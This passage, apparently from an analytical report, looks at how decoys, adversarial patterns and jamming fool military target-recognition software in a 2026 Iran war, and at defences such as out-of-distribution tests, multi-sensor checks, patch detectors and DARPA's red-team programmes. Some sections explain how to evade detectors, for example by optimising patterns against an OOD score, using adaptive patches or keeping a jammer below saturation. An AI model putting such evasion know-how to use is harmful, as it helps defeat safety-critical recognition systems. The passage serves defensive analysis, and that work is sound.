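Dummies could still change the result a great deal. If Iran started with N launchers, and a share s of the K hits that analysts counted as launchers were dummies, the number left is

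N − K(1 − s)

Israel's figures of 470 launchers at the start (N) and 282 hits (K) leave 188 launchers (40%) if none of the hits was on a dummy. If a third of the hits were on dummies, 282 launchers would be left (60%), and if half were, 329 (70%). The one-third and one-half shares are invented, and Israel may already have excluded hits on suspected dummies. The result also depends on the starting number. If Iran had started with 600 launchers and none of the hits was on a dummy, 318 would be left (53%). US officials admitted that their own pre-war estimates were imprecise.

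The White House pointed instead to a fall of about 90% in Iranian missile and drone attacks. This measure doesn't require anyone to identify wreckage, but Iran was also saving its missiles. US officials told *The New York Times* that Iran wanted to keep as much of its launch capability as possible. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* adds that Iran had dispersed its launchers and kept moving them between sites. Launchers could therefore have survived even if US forces hit only genuine targets.

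### Wrong target, wrong count

Bombing a dummy is a targeting error, and recording it as a destroyed launcher is a damage assessment error. Either kind of error can happen without the other. If an analyst spots plywood in the image taken after the strike, the attacker has wasted a munition but the count stays correct. When a bomb buries a real launcher, the target was correct, but the count is wrong if analysts record the launcher as destroyed and its crew digs it out the next day.

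A commander may also bomb a probable dummy on purpose, so hitting a dummy is not always an error. If a surviving launcher would do ten times as much harm as the munition costs, the strike is worthwhile whenever the chance that the launcher is real exceeds 10%.

The April report is evidence that the count is uncertain. The published summaries do not explain how any dummy got onto a target list.

A wrong count can also affect later targeting, because analysts remove launchers from the target list once they record them as destroyed. In July, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November. Some of its surviving launchers may never have been on the list, and analysts may have removed others too early.

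Software may also contribute to the miscount. RUSI lists post-strike assessment among the tasks for which armed forces use AI tools. If the model that misclassified a dummy as a launcher was also used to assess the debris, it might well classify the debris as a destroyed launcher. Whether US forces used the same model for both tasks is not public.

### Kosovo, where people read the images

NATO had a similar dispute after its 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, in which pilots and analysts identified vehicles by eye. Besides the inflatable bridges, Serbian troops built dummy guns from logs and old truck wheels. Three counts of the armour and artillery hit in Kosovo became public.

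| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | About 120 | About 220 | Up to 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| US Air Force search on the ground, as *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The September review credited a pilot with a hit if other evidence, such as cockpit video, supported his report, even when no wreck remained. NATO argued that the Yugoslav army had removed many damaged vehicles. *Newsweek* concluded from the lack of wrecks that most of the claimed hits never happened, and accused the Air Force of suppressing the lower figures, an accusation the Pentagon denied. The September count probably includes some false hits, while the ground search must have missed any vehicles the army had towed away. Decoys explain only part of the gap, since pilots can also miss a real tank or report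 the same one twice.

In Kosovo, people badly overcounted destroyed targets without any recognition software, so an uncertain count in Iran is weak evidence that a recogniser failed. Investigators in Kosovo could inspect the wrecks after the war, but the American assessments of Iran's launchers had no such check.

### The helicopter on the concrete

The best-known claim about a decoy in the Iran war concerns an infrared video that the Israel Defense Forces posted on 4 March, which they said showed a hit on an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Painted Iran Helicopter?* (2026) reports that users on X called the helicopter a painting, because its rotor blades looked the same after the explosion as before. Patricia Marins, an independent defence analyst, also thought it might be a drawing on concrete, distorted to look three-dimensional from above, according to the Vietnamese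 news site Soha.

Other users argued that a small warhead could burst in the cockpit without moving the blades. X users attached a note to the post citing cool shadows, which they called "difficult to impossible" to fake with paint, and smoke passing under the blades. Deccan Herald's *IDF video* reports that the IDF issued no clarification.

The shadows are weaker evidence than the note suggests, because a painted shadow could also look cool if its emissivity were lower than the surrounding concrete's. Smoke passing under a blade would be better evidence, since smoke can't pass under paint. But thin smoke lets much infrared through, so a painted blade might remain visible through the smoke and seem to lie above it.

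A better test is whether the rotor blades shift against the concrete as the camera moves. A real Mi-17's rotor is between 4 and 5 metres above the ground. If the camera's line of sight tilts from 30° to 40° off the vertical, a blade 4.5 metres up shifts by about 1.2 metres, more than twice its own width, while a painted blade stays in place. Satellite images from different times of day would also help, since a real shadow moves with the sun. None of the published accounts of the dispute includes either analysis.

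VietNamNet relays a report by the Iranian news agency WANA, citing Iranian sources, that the air force had moved its jets underground before the war and that three-dimensional ground paintings had deceived the attackers. This claim does not settle the question, because Iran would benefit from the story whether or not it was true. Fabricated images added to the confusion. Islam, of the fact-checking group Dismislab, found that a widely shared image of bombed, painted fighter jets came from Google's AI tools. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation that the helicopter was a decoy, and Fact Crescendo Sri Lanka's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* rejected the claim that Iran had confirmed the tactic shown in the viral image. The fake stills are not evidence about the video, which came from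 the IDF.

As with the decoys hit in Ukraine, a person may have chosen the target, so proof that the helicopter was only painted would not show that a machine-learning recogniser had been fooled. Omer Benjakob, a journalist at *Haaretz*, told NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* that Israel had very likely used advanced data-processing techniques and was probably ahead of the United States in developing independent military AI, but he was not describing this strike.

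### Tracing a strike to the recogniser

To blame a recogniser for a strike on a decoy, an investigator would first need proof that the object was a decoy, from its wreckage or from good independent images. The investigator would then need the software's record from before the strike, including the image, label, score and model version. The investigator would also need the target file to establish whether the location was already on an older list or had come from an intercepted message, and who checked the label, for how long and with what other evidence.

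These records might still not separate the software's error from the analyst's, because a good dummy can fool both. A later test could show analysts similar images with and without the software's yellow boxes. If they accepted 60% of dummies as launchers without the boxes and 75% with them, the boxes would account for 15 of every 75 mistakes, or a fifth. That fraction would understate the software's role if nobody would have opened those images without its alert.

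No published account of the war appears to contain such evidence for any strike on a dummy. The records would be classified, and the US and Israel have little reason to release them.

The bombing of a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war shows how hard it is to assign a cause even when a strike is closely scrutinised. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data, which it calls a human error, but adds that AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in the process. The school was not a decoy, and if the error lay in the record of the building's use, a recogniser could have correctly labelled it as a building and still given no warning.

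Public reporting has tied one other American mistake more directly to AI, though not to image recognition. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, a system that used intercepted signals and open sources led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, summarising O'Connor's article, adds that the error emerged only after US forces had moved to force an inspection of the ship.

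## Detecting decoys and jammed images

Investigators can look for plywood in the wreckage after a strike, but to avoid wasting a munition, the recogniser or its operator has to notice beforehand that an object may be a dummy or that a jammer has spoiled the image. A US Air Force trial shows why a drop in the recogniser's own confidence score is a poor way to detect these problems.

### Confident and wrong in the Air Force trial

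In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports that the program first received data from a sensor looking at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

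The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result cannot show which change lowered performance, though the article calls the difference "a subtle tweak". Simpson blamed the training data. The article mentions no decoys or adversary in the test, so the trial is evidence about unfamiliar conditions, not about deception. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which goes beyond what Simpson said.

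He did not say how many images there were, and his 90% could be an average score or the share of answers above some level of confidence. If it was an average, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, where a well-calibrated program would have a gap near zero. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because even if every correct answer scored 1, the wrong answers must have averaged at least (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.87.

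Many classifiers compute their scores in a way that invites this error. The last layer of the network gives each class k a raw number z, and the softmax function turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with the classes launcher, lorry and tank produces raw outputs of 10, 7 and 7 for a real launcher, and 1, −2 and −2 for an inflatable that only vaguely resembles one. Softmax gives both a launcher score of 0.91 because it keeps only the differences between the raw outputs and discards how strongly the image matched any class.

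### Tests for unfamiliar objects

An out-of-distribution test checks whether an image resembles the training data. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the problem formally. Images are drawn from a mixture of two distributions, P, which supplied the training data, and Q, which did not, and the test must decide which distribution each image came from.

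The simplest test flags an image when its highest softmax score is low, but this inherits the fault just described. Another kind uses the distance d from TRW's 1997 classifier to measure how far the image's features x lie from those of every known class:

u(x) = min over classes c of d²(x, c)

where d(x, c) is the distance to class c, and the software flags the image if u exceeds a set limit. In the earlier example, with predictions of 10 for a warhead and 14 for a balloon and a standard deviation of 1, an object that measures 20 is almost certainly a balloon if those are the only two choices. But it lies six standard deviations from the balloon's average, so u is 36 and the test flags it. A half-inflated balloon that measures 11 has a u of only 1 and passes as a warhead. The test therefore catches strange objects and misses good imitations.

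*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) trained networks on five vehicle classes from MSTAR, a public collection of military radar images, and treated the remaining classes as unknown. The highest softmax score separated known from unknown vehicles more clearly for some sets of unknown vehicles than for others, even where the best threshold hardly changed. The paper concludes that good detection in one setting does not guarantee good detection with other unknowns. This is discouraging for a defender, because the enemy chooses which unknown objects the detector will face.

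*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested how well a classifier for seven MSTAR vehicles could detect several kinds of unfamiliar image. Vehicles held out of training were the hardest to detect and the most like decoys. Adding training images of the known vehicles significantly improved detection of the held-out ones, as measured by AUROC (the probability that the test ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one). The extra images made little difference for images plainly unlike any radar target. Better data on real launchers may therefore help detect dummies, even without images of the dummies.

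Harmless changes also set off the alarm. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested one infrared detector, RPCANet, on four collections of images. It divided the area shared by the predicted and true targets by the total area they cover together. The scores were 0.608, 0.291, 0.543 and 0.001, and the paper attributes the lowest to a collection of tiny ships imaged from space. It also compares the collections by simple attributes such as average brightness, contrast, noise and target size. Software could check these attributes before the recogniser runs. A dazzling laser would probably change several of them, but so would a new sensor or a rough sea.

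How the software responds to an unfamiliar object matters as much as how it detects one. Unfamiliar objects can be real targets, such as a bomber with tyres on its wings or a truck with white stripes. If the software deletes them from the target list, a crew can protect a launcher by making it look odd. If it sends them to an analyst, the enemy can set out 200 cheap, odd-looking objects, which would occupy the analyst for more than three hours at a minute each.

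An opponent who knows the test can also design around it. Someone computing an adversarial pattern would minimise

f(x) + λu(x)

instead of the recogniser's score f(x) alone, where λ sets how much weight the designer gives to looking familiar. The extra term restricts the choice of pattern, so the attack may become weaker or more expensive. A decoy builder faces a similar restriction, because passing the test means resembling a launcher more closely.

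### Heating, shadows and movement

A dummy that matches a launcher in one image may stop matching it when the weather changes or the crew drives away. The numbers in this part come from calculations, not trials.

When a cloud covers the sun, a warm surface approaches its new temperature according to

T(t) = T_end + (T_start − T_end) × exp(−t / τ), with τ = mc / h

where m is the mass behind each square metre of surface, c its heat capacity per kilogram and h the rate at which the surface loses heat. With an h of 15 watts per square metre per degree, a steel plate 10 millimetres thick has a τ of about 41 minutes, while coated fabric weighing 0.6 kilograms per square metre has a τ of about 40 seconds. After two minutes the fabric has gone through 95% of its change in temperature and the plate through 5%. Two thermal images taken two minutes apart could therefore separate an inflatable from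 an armoured vehicle that looked identical in the first.

A decoy maker can slow the cooling cheaply by putting a one-centimetre layer of water behind the fabric. The water stores slightly more heat than the steel plate, though it adds 10 kilograms per square metre. The cooling check can also misclassify a real vehicle as a decoy if the vehicle is draped with a net, because the net cools almost as fast as an inflatable.

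Shadows depend on height. An object of height H casts a shadow of length

L = H / tan(e)

on level ground when the sun is at elevation e. For an object 3.5 metres tall, the shadow shrinks from 4.2 metres to 2.0 as the sun climbs from 40° to 60°. A painted shadow would not change, but a full-size inflatable's would shrink exactly as the real vehicle's does.

Movement may be the strongest clue for mobile launchers. The recogniser in the running example lists 18 real launchers and 30 dummies. Suppose that each real launcher has an even chance of moving on any given day and that dummies never move. After three days, 87.5% of the real launchers will have moved, or about 16 of the 18, and none of the dummies. The opponent can make the clue useless by towing the dummies at night as often as the launchers move, but this takes crews, trucks and fuel, and exposes them to attack. The defender also needs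 continuous surveillance, because the defender cannot tell from occasional images whether one launcher moved or a second one appeared.

Agreement between successive frames is much weaker evidence, because a good decoy causes the same error every time. Sudden disagreement is more useful. Wu and colleagues built a tracker to resist flares that checked for a jump in the mismatch between the aircraft and its stored model, and a laser switched on in mid-flight should cause a similar jump. Any such check uses computing power that the recogniser also needs, which can matter on small platforms. Safdar and colleagues designed theirs for the limited computers aboard tactical ground vehicles.

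### A second sensor on the twenty launchers

Comparing sensors forces the opponent to imitate a target in more than one way. Suppose a second sensor examines the 48 objects the recogniser reported, and passes 90% of the real launchers and 10% of the decoys. That leaves 16.2 real launchers and 3 decoys, so real launchers make up 84% of the remaining objects, up from 37.5%. If the opponent also copies the launcher's signature in the second band and 60% of the decoys pass, 18 decoys remain and the share of real launchers falls to 47%.

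When the software requires both sensors to agree, the share of reports that are real is

a₁a₂R / (a₁a₂R + b₁b₂D)

where R and D are the numbers of launchers and decoys, a₁ and a₂ the rates at which the two sensors pass launchers, and b₁ and b₂ the rates at which they pass decoys. The opponent can respond by raising b₂ with better decoys or by lowering a₂ with camouflage. The software could instead report anything that either sensor flags.

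| Rule and opponent's response | Real reports | False reports | Share real | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 18 | 30 | 37.5% | 2 |
| Both must agree, decoys copy only the first band | 16.2 | 3 | 84% | 3.8 |
| Both must agree, decoys copy both bands | 16.2 | 18 | 47% | 3.8 |
| Both must agree, camouflage cuts a₂ to 30% | 5.4 | 3 | 64% | 14.6 |
| Either is enough, decoys copy only the first band | 19.8 | 33 | 37.5% | 0.2 |

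Requiring both sensors to agree works well against decoys but badly against concealment and jamming, because the opponent has to defeat only one sensor. With camouflage, 64% of the entries on the list are real, but nearly three-quarters of the launchers are missing. Accepting a detection from either sensor protects against concealment and jamming but leaves most of the decoys on the list.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the two sensors err independently, but a carefully built decoy is likely to fool both. The second sensor passes 6 of the 60 decoys. If all 6 are among the 30 that fooled the first, 6 false reports remain instead of 3, and real targets make up 73% of the reports. Jacobs, Renshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Interrogation as a targeting task*, treat separating targets from decoys as its own task, beyond detecting, recognising and identifying an object. Its difficulty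 depends on both the sensor and the fidelity of the decoy, so a rate like 10% applies only to a particular sensor and decoy.

Experiments have so far given limited support for using several bands as a defence. In *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) used VEDAI, a set of aerial vehicle images with colour and infrared channels. They trained a separate copy of one small network on each of six channels, and the copies classified between 73.6% (infrared) and 79.8% (green) of the test images correctly. They then altered the images digitally with six attack methods. Switching to the infrared network countered two of the methods when the attacker had computed the changes on another channel. The other four remained effective on most channels, and the researchers left them to future work.

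An attacker who expects the switch would compute the changes on the infrared channel from the start. The paper also suggests that a vehicle draped in an adversarial pattern would still show a recognisable heat signature. The experiment did not test this, because VEDAI's infrared images record near-infrared light, which is mostly reflected sunlight. Researchers working on heat patterns have already made single patches that work against a visible and a thermal camera together.

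### Real Humvees beside decoys

A hyperspectral sensor records brightness in hundreds of narrow bands, enough to distinguish materials that look the same to the eye. In August 1995 an aircraft carrying one called HYDICE flew over real vehicles, decoys and camouflage nets at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Bergman (1996) analysed the images for a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The utility of hyperspectral data to detect and discriminate actual and decoy vehicles*. The sensor measured 210 bands between 0.4 and 2.5 micrometres. Each pixel covered 0.75 to 3 metres of ground, depending on altitude, so the vehicles' shapes gave little help.

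Bergman compared spectra by the angle between them:

θ = arccos( Σ tᵢrᵢ / √(Σtᵢ² × Σrᵢ²) )

where tᵢ is the brightness of a pixel in band i and rᵢ that of the reference object. Halving every value leaves the angle unchanged, so a vehicle in dimmer light can still match. As an invented example with three bands, a reference of 20, 40, 30 and a dim pixel of 10, 20, 15 have an angle of zero. A canvas surface that measures 25, 35, 35 is 0.16 radians away. Bergman counted anything within 0.1 radians as a match.

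Bergman used each of three real Humvees as the reference in turn, and neither of the two decoys matched any of them. With the decoys as references, no Humvee matched. But the sample is tiny. Even if half of all such decoys would match, a test of two would find no match a quarter of the time. The field crew also couldn't keep one decoy inflated, and Bergman regarded its data as suspect.

The Humvees matched other military vehicles, including an M1 tank. Bergman concluded that the method was recognising the paint, not the vehicle. The camouflage nets stayed outside the 0.1-radian limit. However, a second method, which suppresses the common background spectra and looks for what remains, confused the nets with the Humvees. It did not match three of the four Russian T-72 tanks to the Humvees, perhaps because the tanks' paint had different ingredients.

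The obvious countermeasure is to paint the decoy with the army's own paint. Bergman recommended testing decoys made of other materials and measuring in the laboratory how much military paints vary. A crew could also repaint a real vehicle so that it no longer matches the reference. HYDICE measured reflected sunlight, so the experiment did not test detection at night or of heated decoys in the thermal bands. It is still valuable because it used real vehicles and decoys in a real field.

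### Searching for patches and saturated pixels

A patch detector looks for the attacker's pattern instead of classifying the target. Some patch detectors remove the suspicious region before the recogniser runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared such defences under ordinary attacks and under adaptive ones, in which the attacker accounts for the defence when computing the patch.

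Adaptive patches easily bypassed SAC, which trains a second network to outline patches. They hardly affected PAD, which relies on properties that patches share, because a patch without those properties also loses much of its power over the recogniser. Among defences that use image generators, DIFFender resisted better than NutNet. The explanation given in the comparison is that the random steps in DIFFender's generator make an attack harder to compute. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) also uses randomness, adding defensive patches with randomised patterns to expose a hostile one. Its test set includes photographs of people holding printed patches in 14 situations, and its evaluation covers attackers who know about the defence.

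PAD's good result may not carry over to other conditions. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial detectors trained on little data, tested PAD and other defences and found that patches computed for an undefended detector also worked against defended ones. They lowered the confidence score almost as much as the strongest patch did against the undefended detector, a drop of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can copy the underlying detector might therefore succeed without knowing anything about the defence.

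Saturation is easier to find than a patch, because the pixels are at their maximum value. A basic check computes

s = (number of pixels at the maximum) / (total number of pixels)

and raises an alarm if s is too high. On a 256 × 256 array, a saturated spot 20 pixels wide covers 0.5% of the image and one 100 pixels wide covers 12%. The sun or a nearby flare can also saturate pixels, so the software should look at the spot's shape and its behaviour over several frames. The bands that the Belgian researchers produced in a sensor's readout circuit may not reach the maximum, but a regular rise and fall in the average brightness of the rows would reveal them.

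The benefit is that software can mark the damaged area as "no data" where it would otherwise have reported "no target". A jammer's crew could keep the beam just below saturation to avoid the alarm, but a lower limit would catch that, and a weaker beam leaves more of the scene visible. The crew may not mind being detected anyway. A missile that detects jamming still has to find the aircraft, so the alarm is only useful if it triggers something else, such as home-on-jam, a second sensor or an order to break off. (Image restoration and optical filters address the separate problem of recovering or protecting the picture.)

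### Distractors in CCDNet

Liao and Yin (2026), in *CCDNet*, use "distractor" for background objects that happen to resemble small infrared targets, not for decoys placed to deceive a detector. Their network is meant for tasks such as wilderness rescue and maritime search.

The training method is still relevant because it teaches the network from its own near-mistakes. In each round, the software takes the network's detections and sorts them by confidence. The highest-scoring detection above 0.8 serves as the example of a target, and the three highest between 0.2 and 0.8 serve as distractors. A contrastive loss then penalises the network if the features of targets resemble those of distractors. For one pair of target examples a and p, its usual form is

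loss = −log[ exp(s(a,p)/τ) / (Σ exp(s(a,p′)/τ) + Σ exp(s(a,n)/τ)) ]

where s is the similarity of two sets of features, p′ runs over the target examples and n over the distractors. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest distractors count. As Liao and Yin print the formula, τ stands outside the exponential and cancels out, which is probably a slip in notation.

A second component sharpens the contrast between each target and its immediate surroundings. Together, the two components raised recall from 90.21% to 92.64% and precision from 88.57% to 92.08%, so the share of reports that were false fell from 11.4% to 7.9%. The whole network beat the best earlier method by less, with an F-score 1.55 points higher on one public collection and only 0.01 higher on another. On a third, the paper's text gives a lead of 1.48 points, which agrees with the F-score of 93.32 implied by the listed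 precision and recall but not with the 92.32 in the table.

These gains may not transfer to deliberate decoys, possibly because of the selection rule. An object that the network scores at 0.5 becomes a distractor, and the network learns to reject it. A convincing decoy that scores 0.95 cannot become a distractor, so the network would not learn to reject it, and the decoy could even serve as the example of a target. A well-camouflaged real target that scores 0.5 could also become a distractor. Developers who have real decoys can avoid both problems by labelling them by hand.

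### What retraining on decoys can achieve

Training on hand-labelled decoys gives a recogniser the "none of these" option that Westlake's network lacked. The first obstacle is finding the images. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used 24 training photographs for each of 15 classes of military vehicle, but had images of only seven classes for its tests on camouflage, which covered foliage, nets and multispectral covers. Most of these test images came from the web and showed vehicles close up from the ground, so the main difficulty was identifying the vehicles, not finding them. A recogniser that did well on this set could still miss a camouflaged vehicle seen from a drone. Images of an enemy's decoys are presumably even harder to obtain than images of camouflaged vehicles.

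Even unlimited images would not separate objects that look the same. For any test on images from one sensor, the rate a at which it flags launchers and the rate b at which it flags dummies obey

a − b ≤ V

where V measures how much the two sets of images differ, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose V is 0.5. A recogniser that flags 90% of the launchers must then also flag at least 40% of the dummies, however its developers train it. With 20 launchers and 60 dummies, the list contains 18 real launchers and 24 false ones, a real share of 43%. Retraining moves a poor recogniser towards this limit, whereas a second sensor can raise the limit itself.

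Training on adversarial patterns has produced conflicting results. Alhajjar (2022) recommends it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, but gives no measurements. Wei and colleagues used it to restore most of their detector's performance against an infrared patch. But *ARMOR* found that adversarial training by fine-tuning was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. The amount of data may explain the difference, since *ARMOR* deliberately studied detectors with little data. An opponent who learns of the retraining can also compute a new pattern or build a new dummy, which restarts the cycle described for the painted trucks in Ukraine.

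### Human review

Alhajjar also recommends keeping people involved, because they can recognise an attack and correct the software. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures do not cover decoys, and people may lose much of their advantage against objects built to fool them.

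How much a reviewer helps depends on the type of attack. A reviewer would probably recognise a car with a computed heat pattern, but a car the model misses never reaches the list of reports. A good inflatable reaches the list, but the reviewer may accept it as real. Suppose reviewers keep 95% of the launchers on the list of 48. Rejecting two-thirds of the dummies would then raise the share of real launchers from 37.5% to 63%, while rejecting only a fifth would raise it to 42%.

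Reviewers also need to see enough of the scene around each object. In October 2026 the US Army and DARPA tested four driverless vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky under a programme called RACER. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports that the operator received each detection as a cropped image. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* adds that detection was autonomous but a person had to approve any engagement. A crop speeds up the decision, but it can cut away the clues that expose a dummy, such as missing wheel tracks or a bridge with no road. Letting operators widen the view would add a few seconds per object.

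### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

Developers have tested most of the defences described so far only against attacks they chose themselves. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) tried to make the testing more systematic. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational test office, explained that defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that GARD sought defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* page adds that newer attacks required less knowledge of the target system and withstood countermeasures better.

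GARD's clearest public product is a set of tools. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a test bed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks and can vary the scenario, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that Armory uses. In DefenseScoop (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and attacks that someone could carry out physically. He also said DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Budget documents showed the project winding down in fiscal 2024. Turek's statement gives no success rates, so it is better evidence that the tools exist than that the defences are strong.

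SABER, the programme that followed, tests whole military systems. DARPA writes on its *SABER* page that researchers had usually tried attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, and that nobody had demonstrated them under operational conditions. It concludes that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA's news service that there was no well-developed way to check systems already in service.

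SABER uses a red team, a group that plays the enemy. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the recognition model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings, all of which an enemy can manipulate. The plan covers about two years. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles, improving its methods between exercises, and then repeats the process with drones.

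According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team receives different amounts of information about the system under test, so the exercises can measure how much an opponent gains from knowing the defence. The team also has to consider several sensors at once. A RACER ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar (laser ranging), and a drone carries colour and thermal cameras, so a decoy that fools only the colour camera may not be enough.

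Such a trial also needs an agreed way to score the sensor and the recogniser together. Wegner, Wiehn and Keßler (2025), in *Thermal imager performance evaluation with recorded infrared images*, note that no standard method exists for thermal imagers whose images go to recognition software. They used an infrared projector to show test scenes to real imagers, then ranked the imagers by how well two recognition programs performed on the recordings. The same setup could show dummies beside real vehicles, or add a saturating spot, to measure how each affects misses and false alarms.

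DARPA was still awarding SABER contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA's public descriptions of SABER cover its aims and methods but not how often the red team's attacks succeeded or the defences worked.
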